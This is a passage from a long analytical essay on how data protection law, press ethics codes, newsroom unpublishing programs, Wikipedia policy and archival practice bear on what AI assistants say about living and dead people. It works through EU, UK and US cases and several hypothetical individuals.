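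Lawyers also disagree about how far a developer must go. Juliussen and colleagues, whom *Models in the dark* quotes, argue that people can demand full retraining without their data, because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. CNIL's guidance is that a developer may in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. Retraining a frontier model because one person dislikes mentions of a planning dispute would be wildly disproportionate, so CNIL seems right about the ordinary case. But a developer that refuses to retrain on grounds of cost should still offer a cheaper remedy. Grasshoff and colleagues doubt that output filters satisfy the law, since the data stays in the model, and would reserve them for emergencies. Still, if someone's complaint is about what users read, a filter that blocks a false claim gives them most of what they wanted.

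### The amendments under negotiation

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), companies would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights and offer an "unconditional right to object".

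The proposal covers the operation of AI systems as well as their training, and William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) describes the unconditional right as applying wherever such processing occurs. Taken literally, that would let the minister forbid every assistant in Europe to discuss her, a restriction no search engine has ever had to accept. The Commission was presumably thinking of people who don't want their data used for training, where an unconditional right seems modest because a developer loses very little by leaving one person's data out.

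On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its own version, now numbered Article 88bis. In *AI* (2026), noyb says the new text refers only to the existing right under Article 21 and calls the change a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It complains that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that people would get no new safeguards. The first complaint looks exaggerated. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Article 6, which includes the balancing test, would remain the legal basis. The second complaint is fair about training, but for AI systems' answers the Council's version is better than the Commission's, because a developer could still refuse an objection from someone the public needs to know about.

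Supporters see the change mainly as a way to end legal uncertainty. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts it among the package's gains because doubts about the legal basis have held back European developers. Many companies already rely on legitimate interests for training, as Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out, so the amendment would largely confirm what they do.

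White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also refused to narrow the definition of personal data. None of this is law yet. The three institutions can negotiate a final text only after the European Parliament settles its position, which it expected to do in February 2027. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that a split in the Parliament's largest group had paused its talks.

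### Enforcement

Europeans formally have strong rights against AI developers, but regulators have done little to establish how those rights apply to a chatbot's answers.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took the strongest action. It temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante found that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, told people too little about this, failed to report a data breach and had no system for checking users' ages, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Guido Scorza, one of the six people whose names ChatGPT blocked, was on the Garante's board.

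A court in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether any of it was correct. Under the GDPR, the lead authority for a company that operates across the EU is normally the one in the country where the company has its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But on February 15, 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main European establishment, and the Garante didn't issue its decision until nine months later.

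The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that ended before February 2024. The court disagreed, as ADVANT Nctm explains in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). If jurisdiction depended on whether a violation was finished or continuing, a court would have to examine the violation before it knew which authority could investigate. The court instead applied the rule that a case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. It ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land (2026) reports that the other investigating authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

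The accusations against OpenAI therefore remain undecided. Even if the fine had stood, Varnholt could have learned very little from it about her own position, because none of the violations the Garante listed concerned a refusal to correct, erase or stop repeating something about a particular person.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026, though one had privately said its decision was ready to publish. noyb's complaints about ChatGPT's false statements are still pending. Fines are rare under the GDPR, and EDPB figures cited by PPC Land show that 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in one.

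Regulators have got more out of companies through informal pressure. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice and let people opt out of training. Ireland's authority persuaded Meta to postpone training on Europeans' public posts for almost a year. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using such posts to train Grok. These gains mostly concern training data. A person who objects to a model's output still has no decision from a lead authority to cite to its developer.

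### The United States

American law protects speech by default and has never had a general right to be forgotten. William James Sidis, a child prodigy who lectured on four-dimensional geometry at Harvard at 11, avoided attention as an adult and took clerical jobs. In 1937 The New Yorker tracked him down and published a mocking profile that described his rented room, his laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. He sued for invasion of privacy and lost.

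In Sidis v. F-R Publishing (1940), the appeals court ruled for a magazine that had published an article about Sidis, because he had once been famous and people were still curious about what became of him. It did so even though it called the article merciless and accepted that he had gone to great lengths to escape the public. The court left room for a claim over revelations so intimate and unwarranted that they would outrage the community's sense of decency. Its reasoning is nearly the opposite of Google Spain, under which time and obscurity count in the person's favor.

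Florida Star v. B.J.F. (1989) went further, in a case involving a person who had done nothing to attract attention. A woman reported to the police that a stranger had robbed and raped her. The police put the report, which included her full name, in their press room, where a trainee reporter copied it. The newspaper printed her name, against its own policy and a Florida statute. A man then phoned her mother and threatened to rape the woman again, and she moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000.

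The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The Court left open the possibility that a state could meet this standard, but objected that here the state itself had released the name and that the law imposed liability automatically, even if the name was already known. It also objected that the law applied only to mass media, so someone who maliciously spread the name around town would not have broken it.

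The abducted woman would therefore have very little chance of stopping an American assistant from naming her. Newspapers printed her name lawfully, and the crime is a matter of public significance. A state could pass a law against AI systems naming crime victims, but if the law didn't also cover newspapers and search engines, it would have one of the defects that caused Florida's to fail. The developer would still have to show that an assistant's output is protected as speech, which the court in the Garcia case wasn't ready to decide.

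California has gone further than any other state in giving people control of their data, but its definitions make these rights narrower than Europe's. Its privacy act lets residents ask a company to delete personal information that the company collected *from* them. This covers a user's own chats, but not what a developer collected about Varnholt from council minutes or a newspaper. The act also gives residents a right to correct inaccurate information, but its definition of personal information excludes government records, facts from widely distributed media, and lawfully obtained, truthful information of public concern. The right to delete also has an exception for free speech.

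Two later laws go somewhat further. Since 2025 the act has stated that personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it, so California agrees with the EDPB rather than Hamburg. The Delete Act lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, including brokers they never dealt with, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. This could help keep the soil chemist's home address off the people-search sites that assistants read. The Delete Act doesn't clearly bind AI developers, because it defines a data broker as a company that sells personal information about people it has no direct relationship with, and selling subscriptions to an assistant isn't clearly selling personal information.

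### The electrician's burglaries

Before giving an electrician a key, a customer asks an AI assistant about him, and it finds an old local newspaper report of his burglaries.

In the EU he can't ask for a correction, because the report is true. He can object, and his own situation gives him several grounds: the law treats the conviction as spent, he hasn't been in trouble for 23 years, and he could lose his livelihood. The developer must then show a compelling reason to keep telling people about the conviction, and Article 10 makes this harder because it covers data about convictions. If the objection succeeds, he can also ask for erasure.

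The developer does have an argument, since burglary matters to someone choosing whom to let into a house. In NT1 and NT2 v Google (2018), an English judge applied the principles of Google Spain to two businessmen with spent convictions, and considered how much the connection between an old crime and present work should count. NT1, who had conspired to falsify accounts, lost largely because he was still in business, showed no remorse and had gone on misleading people. NT2, who had conspired to intercept communications, won because he had admitted his guilt and his offence had little bearing on his current work.

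The electrician has behaved like NT2, but his offences, like NT1's, have more to do with his work. He would probably win anyway. His offences are older than either man's, he has no public role, and the legislature already considered what people like his customers need to be told when it made such convictions spent. If he had burgled a customer's house five years ago, he would almost certainly lose.

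If the electrician won, the assistant would leave the burglaries out of its answer when a customer asked, "Is he any good?" The newspaper could keep its report, unless he also had a claim against the archive like the one the European Court of Human Rights considered in Hurbain v. Belgium. If the customer asks outright whether he has a criminal record, the assistant still mustn't say no. It could say that it doesn't look up old convictions of private individuals, provided it gives the same answer about electricians who have none.

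If he lived in California, the Reader's Digest ruling, which once protected a man from reminders of an eleven-year-old robbery, would no longer help him. The state's supreme court abandoned it in Gates v. Discovery Communications (2004). A television documentary had named a man who served his sentence years earlier for helping to cover up a murder, and the court held that he couldn't sue over facts from public court records. Sealing the record might not help either. In Martin v. Hearst (2015), a federal appeals court let newspapers keep reports of a woman's arrest online, even though Connecticut law treated her as never having been arrested once the charges were dropped. The court reasoned that the law changed her legal status but not the fact that she had been arrested.

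California's deletion right wouldn't cover information about a man's two burglaries if the developer got it from a newspaper rather than from him. He could ask the developer to leave the burglaries out, but it could ignore him. If the assistant misreported the burglaries as an armed robbery, he could sue for defamation, though he would first have to find a customer who had read and believed the claim.

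## Public interest and the practice of journalists

The electrician's case, like most of the legal ones, depends partly on whether the public has an interest in knowing about him. Courts usually decide this years after publication, but journalists decide it every day, often within an hour, and their professional bodies have written down much of how they do it.

### Public interest, fame and curiosity

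Information is in the public interest if people generally benefit from being able to learn it, for instance because it helps them decide whom to vote for, avoid a danger or find out how somebody is using power over them. Curiosity alone isn't enough, and IPSO (2024), which regulates most British newspapers, warns in its guidance on children that the public interest does not mean "something which the public is interested in".

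According to the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full*, which IPSO enforces, the public interest includes exposing crime or serious impropriety, protecting public health, disclosing a miscarriage of justice and keeping the public from being misled. The code also recognizes a public interest in freedom of expression itself, which alone would justify printing almost anything. But editors who rely on the public interest must show that they reasonably believed publication would serve it and be proportionate to it, and explain how they reached that decision at the time. This last requirement is a good one because it makes it harder for editors to come up with a justification after a complaint arrives.

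A public figure is a person whose office, work or deliberate conduct gives others good reason to discuss that part of their life. An official who awards road contracts is a public figure in that role, even if nobody outside the ministry has heard of him. A toddler in a video with eighty million views is famous but not a public figure, because nobody needs to know anything about her.

American libel law has a similar idea. In Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), the Supreme Court held that someone who steps into a particular controversy becomes a public figure for that controversy only, while a few people are so famous that they count as public figures for all purposes. But Gertz was about how hard it should be to win a libel case, not about privacy. A film star may have to accept more criticism than other people and still be entitled to keep a bowel condition out of the press.

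### How people come to be known

People who seek attention give up some of their claim to be left alone, roughly in proportion to the attention they sought. An actor who sells his wedding photographs to a magazine can't complain much when the magazine reports his divorce. Under the UK code, IPSO takes account of what complainants have disclosed about themselves. But a novelist who gives interviews about her books hasn't invited anyone to write about her son's illness.

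Some people become known through one event. In October 2003 the Chicago Cubs were five outs from their first World Series in 58 years when a fan reached for a foul ball that an outfielder might have caught. The Cubs lost the game and then the series. A Chicago newspaper printed the fan's name, police had to guard his home, and he has avoided publicity ever since. Baseball fans had good reason to discuss the play, but they did not need his name to understand it.

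Ilse Varnholt and the island's doctor are known only locally. The islanders have as good a reason to discuss their doctor as a country has to discuss its prime minister, but there may be only a few hundred islanders. A town newspaper mostly reaches people with a reason to know about local figures, whereas an AI assistant answers anyone and usually can't tell an islander from a curious stranger. The question often helps show whether the person has such a reason, since a patient would ask whether the doctor is licensed but mostly wouldn't ask why his wife left.

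### What the fact has to do with the role

The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association whose ethics code many journalism schools teach, has long treated private people differently from public figures. SPJ (2014) told journalists that private people are entitled to more control over what is published about them than public figures and others who seek power or attention are.

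The idea that public figures have less claim to privacy than private people works as a rule of thumb, but it can mislead in both directions. A transport minister's miscarriage is no more the voters' business than anyone else's, while a bus driver's blackouts matter a great deal to his passengers. Asking how a fact relates to the person's role is usually more useful.

The British model Naomi Campbell had told the press that she didn't take drugs. When the Daily Mirror discovered that she was going to Narcotics Anonymous, her lawyers accepted that it could report that she was an addict and was getting treatment, because she had misled the public. They objected to the details of the meetings and to a photograph of her outside one. In 2004 Britain's highest court ruled for her by three votes to two. Her false statement, rather than her fame, had made her addiction relevant, and it gave the paper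 no reason to describe the meetings.

Relevance is hard to use as a test because people disagree about what is relevant, as Volokh argued about the transgender student president. Status is also much quicker to check, which is presumably why OpenAI looks for a Wikipedia page. A better way for developers to save effort is to make firm rules for the kinds of fact that rarely bear on anyone's role, such as a home address. Under the UK code, for example, editors can't use a parent's fame as their sole justification for publishing details of a child's private life.

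### What the press codes do with requests

Neither the UK Editors' Code of Practice nor the code of the US Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) gives people a general right not to be named. Both have provisions for particular groups, which mostly apply whether or not anybody asks. Members of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) agree by contract to follow the UK code, while the SPJ code is voluntary.

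| Who might be named | SPJ's 2014 code | UK Editors' Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims of sex crimes | Use heightened sensitivity | Don't identify them without adequate justification and the legal freedom to do so |
| Minors | Use heightened sensitivity | Generally don't name under-18s between arrest and a youth court appearance |
| Adults not yet charged | Consider the implications first | No specific rule |
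| Relatives of the accused | No specific rule | Generally don't identify them without consent unless they are genuinely relevant |
| Confidential sources | Reserve anonymity for people who may come to harm and have information nobody else can supply | Protect them, as a moral obligation |

A request to be left alone has the most force under the UK code's harassment clause. Journalists must stop questioning, phoning or following people who ask them to stop, unless they can show a public interest in continuing. So a person in Britain can usually stop a reporter from pursuing them, but not from publishing the article.

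Newsrooms withhold the names of rape victims partly because publicity can expose them to more harm, as it did the woman in the Florida Star case, and partly because naming them may discourage others from going to the police. Geneva Overholser, then the editor of The Des Moines Register, argued in 1989 that withholding only these names adds to the stigma of rape. After reading the column, a rape survivor let the paper tell her story under her own name. Overholser may have been right about stigma, but the survivor chose to challenge it, and a newspaper that names a woman against her will to make the same point is using her.

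The UK press code protects children accused of crimes more strictly than the law requires, according to InPublishing's *Editors’ Code of Practice revised*. Adult suspects have less protection, and the arguments for and against naming them are more evenly matched. Police drop many investigations, and readers tend to remember the arrest. But publishing a name sometimes brings other victims forward, and an investigation is easy to drop as a favor if nobody may report it. British courts have gone further than the press code in protecting suspects. In Bloomberg v ZXC (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy about it until they are charged, though a strong enough public interest can outweigh that.

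The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ) tightened its guidance in October 2026, when 93% of voting members approved a revised code, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). Under the new code, journalists should respect the presumption of innocence while a criminal case is being resolved. They must also give people a fair opportunity to respond to allegations, with no exceptions, as The Media Integrity Project's *False Equivalence* (2026) reports. Under the 2014 code, they were expected only to seek a response diligently.

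Sometimes people ask journalists not to name someone else. Tom and Caren Teves, who lost their son in the 2012 shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, founded a campaign called No Notoriety. It asks news organizations to limit their use of mass killers' names and pictures except while a suspect is at large. Some killers want to be famous and study earlier killers. In 2018, the criminologists Adam Lankford and Eric Madfis proposed that journalists leave out killers' names and photographs but report everything else.

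Neither SPJ's 2014 code nor the UK code has a rule against naming killers, and journalists have reasons to resist one. Publishing the name lets other reporters find out how the killer got his gun and who ignored the warnings. It also lets people catch mistakes, as when several news organizations named the killer's brother after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012. It is hard to test whether leaving out the name prevents killings, because some outlet nearly always prints it. Still, a reporter can investigate under the name without repeating it in every headline, and an assistant can explain how an attack happened without profiling the attacker.

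### Second thoughts about old stories

American newspapers almost never have to change accurate stories, but some have started doing it voluntarily. In July 2018, Cleveland.com began letting people ask it to remove their names from stories about minor crimes they had committed, according to iMediaEthics' *Cleveland.com's new 'right to be forgotten' program removes names*. It removes names from some stories about cases whose records a court has expunged, but leaves the stories up. NPR's *From Cleveland to Boston, Newsrooms Revisit Old Stories* (2021) describes a short web form that asks for the person's name, the stories and an explanation.

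Chris Quinn, the editor, asked Nieman Lab, "How long does somebody have to pay for a mistake?" A woman asked him to remove a man's name from a story because the story didn't match how his family remembered him. Quinn agreed, but he told Folkenflik (2021) that he still didn't know if he had made the right call and that "we don't have best practices."

The Boston Globe followed in January 2021 with a program called Fresh Start. The Hill's *Boston Globe to allow people named in arrest reports to apply* reports that the program is open to people who were acquitted, never charged or convicted long ago. A committee of ten employees considers each case, and organizations can't apply, according to Newser's *Newspaper to Take Appeals on Old Coverage*. In *Globe's Fresh Start initiative* (2021), the Globe said it would act on only some cases and set a particularly high standard for public figures and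 serious crimes. The Globe can add new information to a story or keep the story out of search results. It can also remove a name, as New England Public Media's *Offering To Revise Archives* (2021) explains.

WCPO, an American news station, generally doesn't remove content. It will consider doing so only after the courts have resolved the case and the person has served any sentence, and the person has to supply documents that prove this.

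The electrician could apply to the Globe, since his conviction is 23 years old, and the committee would have to decide whether burgling two houses is a serious crime. The committee would have the original story and colleagues who know how the paper reported it, which a developer usually lacks.

According to Newser, Deborah Dwyer, who studied these programs at the Missouri School of Journalism, objects that old stories can still be valuable and that people who know how to ask will benefit more than people who don't. The second objection is hard to answer with any system that relies on requests. Changing what newspapers publish in the first place helps more. Cleveland.com no longer names people in new stories about minor crimes, and an editor at another newsroom told NPR that she expected fewer requests because it had cut back on the arrests it covers. One of the earliest requests she received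 came after an article about a teenager arrested for shoplifting condoms went viral.

If Cleveland.com removes a name from a story, an AI assistant trained on an earlier copy may undo that work by revealing the name. A developer that learns of the change should normally follow it, because the people responsible for the story have reconsidered it and decided that it works without the name. The developer might reasonably disagree with the removal if the person named has since run for sheriff.

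### A blogger's surname

In June 2020, a psychiatrist deleted his popular blog, Slate Star Codex, which he wrote as Scott Alexander, his first and middle names. Cade Metz, a technology reporter for The New York Times, was preparing an article about the blog. According to Alexander, Metz told him that the paper's policy was to use real names and that he couldn't change it.

Alexander gave two main reasons for wanting his surname left out. Psychiatrists try hard to keep their personal lives from their patients, and a patient who looked him up would find years of his opinions. He also feared for his safety. He had received death threats, and readers who disliked the blog had phoned his workplace pretending to be dissatisfied patients to get him fired. He reasoned that without a blog there would be no story. Thousands of people signed a petition asking the paper not to name him.

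The Times wouldn't discuss an article it hadn't published, but said it aims to give readers all the accurate and relevant information it can when it reports on influential people. When the article appeared, Metz added that the surname was easy to find. People had shared it online for years, Alexander had put it on a piece in a scientific journal, and Google suggested it when Metz searched for the pen name.

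Newspapers have decent general reasons to print names. Readers can check a named writer's qualifications and interests, and a newspaper that leaves names out on request has to decide whose fears justify it. Alexander's supporters replied that the Times had let other people keep their pseudonyms. The Times was also entitled to write about the blog, which had influential readers in Silicon Valley, even if Alexander objected.

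But it is hard to see what the surname would have told those readers. They had reason to want to know that he was a psychiatrist, but he had never hidden that. The argument that the name was easy to find also doesn't address Alexander's fear. People who started from the blog could already find his surname, but he was afraid of patients who would search for the surname, and an article in the Times would probably have become one of the first things they saw.

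Alexander left his job, set up his own practice and started a new blog in January 2021, where he published his full name. The Times used his name in its article the following month. Being named did much less damage by then, but only because he had rearranged his working life to prepare for it.

### Wikipedia's rules on living people

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it can't rely on its editors having professional training. In 2005 John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor, found that the Wikipedia article about him had for months linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. Someone had made up the claim as a joke. Soon afterwards, Wikipedia adopted a policy on living people that is stricter than the rules at many newspapers.

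Wikipedia's policy on living people requires editors to remove unsourced or poorly sourced contentious claims immediately, without discussing them first. If several reliable sources have documented an allegation against a public figure, it belongs in the article even if the person objects to it. For people who aren't public figures, editors should seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that they committed a crime unless a court has convicted them.

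Editors generally shouldn't write a biography of someone whom reliable sources mention only in connection with one event and who otherwise keeps a low profile, but they can write about the event. They also can't use court records, property records or similar documents to support claims about a living person. The records may be accurate, but an editor who digs them out is investigating the person, and nobody has checked that the records are about the right person.

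Editors also give some weight to the wishes of the people they write about. If people object to having their full birth date in an article, editors should give only the year. If a relatively unknown person asks for their article to be deleted, volunteers discuss it as they would any other proposed deletion. An article usually stays when the discussion ends without agreement, but in this case the administrator who closes the discussion may delete the article because the person asked. The same request from a senator would fail, as would one from a little-known person if most editors thought the article should stay.

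That seems about right for a bare wish, and it suits an assistant. If Varnholt asks a developer to leave out the planning quarrel and there is no clear reason to mention or hide it, the assistant may as well leave it out.

### What an assistant can borrow

An assistant can apply many of these rules without a reporter. It needs only the question and the published sources to apply the rules on victims, minors and relatives, and it can consider how a fact relates to someone's role. Wikipedia's ban on using public records is especially useful because an assistant can collect property notices and court files much faster than any volunteer.

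A newspaper has to decide once, for all its readers, whether to print a name, while an assistant can decide separately for each question. It can mention the fan without naming him when someone asks how the Cubs lost, and name the firm when a customer asks who built the school that collapsed.

SPJ's new rule on responses is harder for an assistant to follow. An assistant can't telephone the minister for comment. Some assistants can send email, but neither Varnholt nor the users would want an assistant to write to her whenever anyone looked her up. It can look for a public reply from the person and put it next to the allegation. Private people have rarely published one, so an assistant should be slower to repeat an accusation against a private person than a newspaper that has talked to that person.

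Editors also choose when to publish. They can withhold a victim's name until the police have told her parents, or wait a day when the facts are changing quickly. An assistant answers whenever someone asks, which might be ten minutes after an arrest or the night before an election. But it can say how old its information is and decline to name a suspect identified only on social media.

Newspapers and AI assistants differ most in how their mistakes can be corrected. A newspaper can add a correction to an article, where later readers will see it. By the time anyone discovers an assistant's mistake about a person, the user has closed the chat and may have turned that person down for a job. The developer can fix future answers, but it has no routine way of reaching people who have already read the mistaken one.

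*Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes a draft of the Society of Professional Journalists' code that holds journalists responsible for their work whatever technology they use. The drafters had reporters in mind, but Chris Vaccaro, the society's president at the time, told the magazine that the code could apply to "everybody creating content". Although an AI developer isn't a journalist, if the developer can't ask for comment, wait a day or correct what people have already read, it should need better evidence than a newspaper does before its assistant accuses anyone.

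### The minister, the abducted woman and the nurse

The investigation of the transport minister concerns public money that she controls, so it is directly related to her office. Her brother would normally be protected as a relative, but his firm got the contracts, which makes him relevant too. An assistant that mentions the investigation should name the newspaper, include any denial she has made, and state that prosecutors haven't charged her. If a user asks what she has done about rural buses, the assistant doesn't need to mention the investigation. Her request for silence until the investigation ends is harder to grant because investigations don't reliably end before elections.

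Newspapers had a good reason to print the abducted girl's name, because someone might have seen her. That reason ended when she was found, and journalists have stopped naming victims at that point before. In August 2002, American broadcasters showed the names and faces of two teenagers abducted in California. After police rescued them and the sheriff said they had been raped, some newsrooms stopped naming them, although millions of people already knew their names.

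An assistant can fully answer a question about what happened, or how the police behaved, without naming the survivor, even though her name is in the title of a documentary and withholding it may seem futile. Under the UK code, IPSO would take into account how much is already public. A user who asks for the documentary probably has to be given its title, but the assistant doesn't need to add what she is called now or where she works. If she later chose to campaign for missing children under her own name, as some survivors have, the assistant should name her as a campaigner.

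The nurse has reason to worry about a 2009 precedent, in which an English judge let The Times name a detective who wrote a prize-winning blog about policing as NightJack. The judge held that blogging is essentially a public activity, so the detective couldn't reasonably expect his identity to stay private. His police force disciplined him. It later turned out that a Times reporter had broken into his email account, and the paper paid the detective damages.

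The judge had a point, since readers can assess criticism of the police better if they know who is making it. But knowing that the writer is a serving detective, or a nurse on a particular kind of ward, usually helps them more than knowing her name. A patient who thinks the nurse got his case wrong can complain to the hospital or reply on the blog without knowing her name. Her name would matter if she had invented her patients, or if a rival hospital group was paying her.

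A reporter who suspected that could look for the payments, put the evidence to her and then decide whether to name her. An assistant that compares her posts with the staff newsletter starts with no evidence of wrongdoing and can only guess who wrote them. Her managers might act on the guess anyway, and if it is wrong, they will discipline a nurse who didn't write the posts.

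## The historical record and people who have died

Journalists mostly ask what their readers need to know now. Historians, genealogists and courts may want the same information fifty years later, for reasons nobody can predict, and by then many of the people it concerns will be dead.

### The case for leaving the record alone

When Ilse Varnholt asks a developer to leave out the planning quarrel, the two of them can argue about it, but someone who writes the town's history in 2070 can neither agree to losing the information nor object. Keeping too much is also easier to correct than keeping too little, because a later archivist can restrict access to a record, but nobody can restore one once every copy is gone.

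People cannot tell in advance which facts will matter. A patient sterilized by force in 1950 might well have wanted her medical records destroyed. But the European Archives Group's *Guidance on data protection for archive services* (2018) notes that some countries were able to compensate people decades after their forced sterilization because archives had kept their medical records intact.

A third worry is that the people who ask not to be discussed are not typical. Suppose doctors convicted of drunk driving get their names out of newspaper archives more often than truck drivers do, because they can afford lawyers. A historian who later counts the names will conclude that doctors hardly ever drove drunk. Each removal might have been harmless, but together they distort the record, and the historian has no way to correct for it.

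The archivists give the best reply, which is that "storing personal data is not the same as providing access." Italian archives close documents that reveal someone's religion or politics for 40 years, and documents about health or sex life for 70. Records that identify a mother who chose to give birth anonymously stay closed for 100 years. In 1977, an American judge similarly sealed the FBI's secret recordings of Martin Luther King Jr. in the National Archives for 50 years.

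This answers most of the argument. The historian in 2070 needs to be able to find the council minutes, but gains nothing if an assistant tells Varnholt's new neighbors about the quarrel today. However, whoever controls a closed record may have their own reasons for keeping it closed; for example, a police force that cites victims' privacy may be protecting its officers.

### A doctor's name in a newspaper archive

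The leading European case on newspaper archives is the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023). (This court sits in Strasbourg and is separate from the EU's.)

In November 1994 the Belgian daily Le Soir printed an article of about twenty lines on a series of fatal road accidents. It gave the full name of a doctor, referred to as G in the judgment. He had been drinking when he caused a crash that killed two people and injured three. In 2000 a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence, and in 2006 he obtained rehabilitation, which takes a conviction off a person's judicial record. In 2008 Le Soir put its archive online for free. By 2012 the article was the first Google result for his name.

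G. was still practicing, and feared for his job and his patients. In 2010 he asked the newspaper to remove the article or at least his name. The newspaper refused, though it wrote to Google three times to ask it to delist the article, and said it got no answer. G. sued, and in 2013 a court ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with an X and pay one euro in damages. Two higher Belgian courts upheld the order. Hurbain then complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that the order violated his freedom of expression.

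He lost by twelve votes to five in the Grand Chamber, the court's highest formation, although the majority started from a principle that favored him. Archives must as a general rule remain "authentic, reliable and complete", so judges may alter them only as far as strictly necessary, and anyone requesting a change must substantiate serious harm. The court then set out seven criteria for weighing such a request.

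Five years earlier, the same court had let an archive stand. The European Court of Human Rights' *M.L. and W.W. v. Germany* (2018) concerned two half-brothers sentenced to life in 1993 for murdering a very popular actor. As their release approached, they asked a radio station, a magazine and a newspaper to take their names out of old reports online. Courts in Hamburg agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed them, reasoning that a general duty to delete reports naming offenders would erase history. Strasbourg unanimously accepted that decision. It used an older list of criteria, but the facts fit the later one:

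| Criterion from 2023 | G. | The half-brothers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nature of the information | A fatal accident that one article covered | A murder that the whole country followed |
| Time passed | 16 years from the article to his first request | About 14 years from conviction to lawsuit |
| Interest today | At most a statistic about road safety | Still a matter of public debate, partly because they had kept seeking a retrial |
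| Fame, and conduct since | Unknown, and avoided the press | Known from the trial, and had sent documents to the press |
| Harm from staying online | Patients and colleagues could easily find it | A reminder of the crime as they returned to society |
| Ease of access | Free, and high in searches for his name | Marked as old news or behind a paywall |
| Effect on the press | One name replaced, with the printed copy intact | A risk that editors would drop names or whole reports |

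G. had a much stronger claim. But in both cases the Strasbourg court was reviewing a decision by national judges, and it overrides a careful decision only for strong reasons. Frédéric Krenc, who voted with the majority in G.'s case, wrote that as a Belgian judge he might have decided differently. The ruling therefore allows such orders but doesn't require newspapers to go through their archives and remove names.

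Krenc also distinguished the value of the article from the value of naming the driver. He thought the two deaths were still serious, but found it hard to see what the driver's identity adds to a report about road accidents twenty years later. He doubted that people who search an archive by name are usually doing historical research. Biographers and genealogists do search this way, though people looking up a practicing doctor are probably more often curious patients than biographers.

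Carlo Ranzoni, writing for the five dissenters, wanted the court to protect a "right to remember". He argued that an unknown person may become prominent and that an old report may help explain a new event. He also argued that editors who expect demands like G.'s may leave names out from the start, or give in to avoid the cost of a lawsuit. He thought G. had shown no serious harm, although the article had been online for two years when G. first complained. In his view, search engines had caused the problem, so courts should consider delisting first and alter an archive only as a last resort.

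Ranzoni's best point is about delisting. G. objected to people finding the article under his name, and delisting would have stopped that without changing the text. But in practice he had little chance of getting the article delisted, because he sued two years before the Google Spain ruling, Google had apparently ignored the newspaper's letters, and Hurbain opposed the tags that would have hidden the page from search engines.

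Ranzoni was also right that the surviving printed copy is a poor safeguard for the future, since many newspapers now appear only online. Le Soir had a private master copy of its digital archive, which could have preserved the name for historians. Its lawyer told the court that the newspaper had changed that copy too, although the Belgian appeal court's reasoning hadn't required this. Ni Chinneide (2023), in *Hurbain v Belgium*, defends the outcome as a fair balance. It was fair to G., but a court that makes such an order should make sure somebody keeps the original.

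The electrician could make the same argument against his local paper. His burglaries are older than G.'s accident was, though they have more to do with his work. His claim against an AI developer should be easier to win, because an assistant can leave out the burglaries without changing anyone's archive. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in the German case. It said search engines may have greater obligations to people than publishers do, because search engines' main interest is in helping users identify information about a person and build a profile.

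### Archive, guide or neither

A developer might answer that its assistant is a kind of archive. The GDPR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), makes exceptions to the right to erasure for archiving and research. Article 89 also allows EU countries to exempt archives from other rights, including correction and objection, if safeguards are in place and the archive uses no more personal data than it needs. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, quotes a draft archive rule that would exempt archiving from objections because they would defeat the purpose of archiving.

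These exceptions don't extend to everyone who stores old information. The European Archives Group explains that public-interest archiving covers only bodies with a legal obligation to acquire records, preserve them and provide access. AI developers have no such obligation, unlike national archives. A developer could try to claim the research exception instead, and the European Commission has proposed to define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. But as with journalism, a historian who uses the assistant can claim the exception for that work, and the developer can't rely on it for other users. The National Archives in Britain likewise distinguishes archiving from what readers later do with the material.

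Language models would be unreliable archives for records such as council minutes, because they only reconstruct what they learned and go out of service when developers replace them. An assistant that searches is more like an archivist who knows roughly what is in the boxes and tells visitors where to look.

Archivists already accept limits on that kind of help. The European guidance tells them not to put online any document or catalogue that could harm a living person's dignity. It adds that they can block searches by name while leaving the document findable under other terms. The consultation version of the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019) counted web archives such as archive.org among the search engines that may have to delist pages. If a site that actually preserves pages can be asked to stop listing one under a person's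 name, an assistant has no good claim to be exempt.

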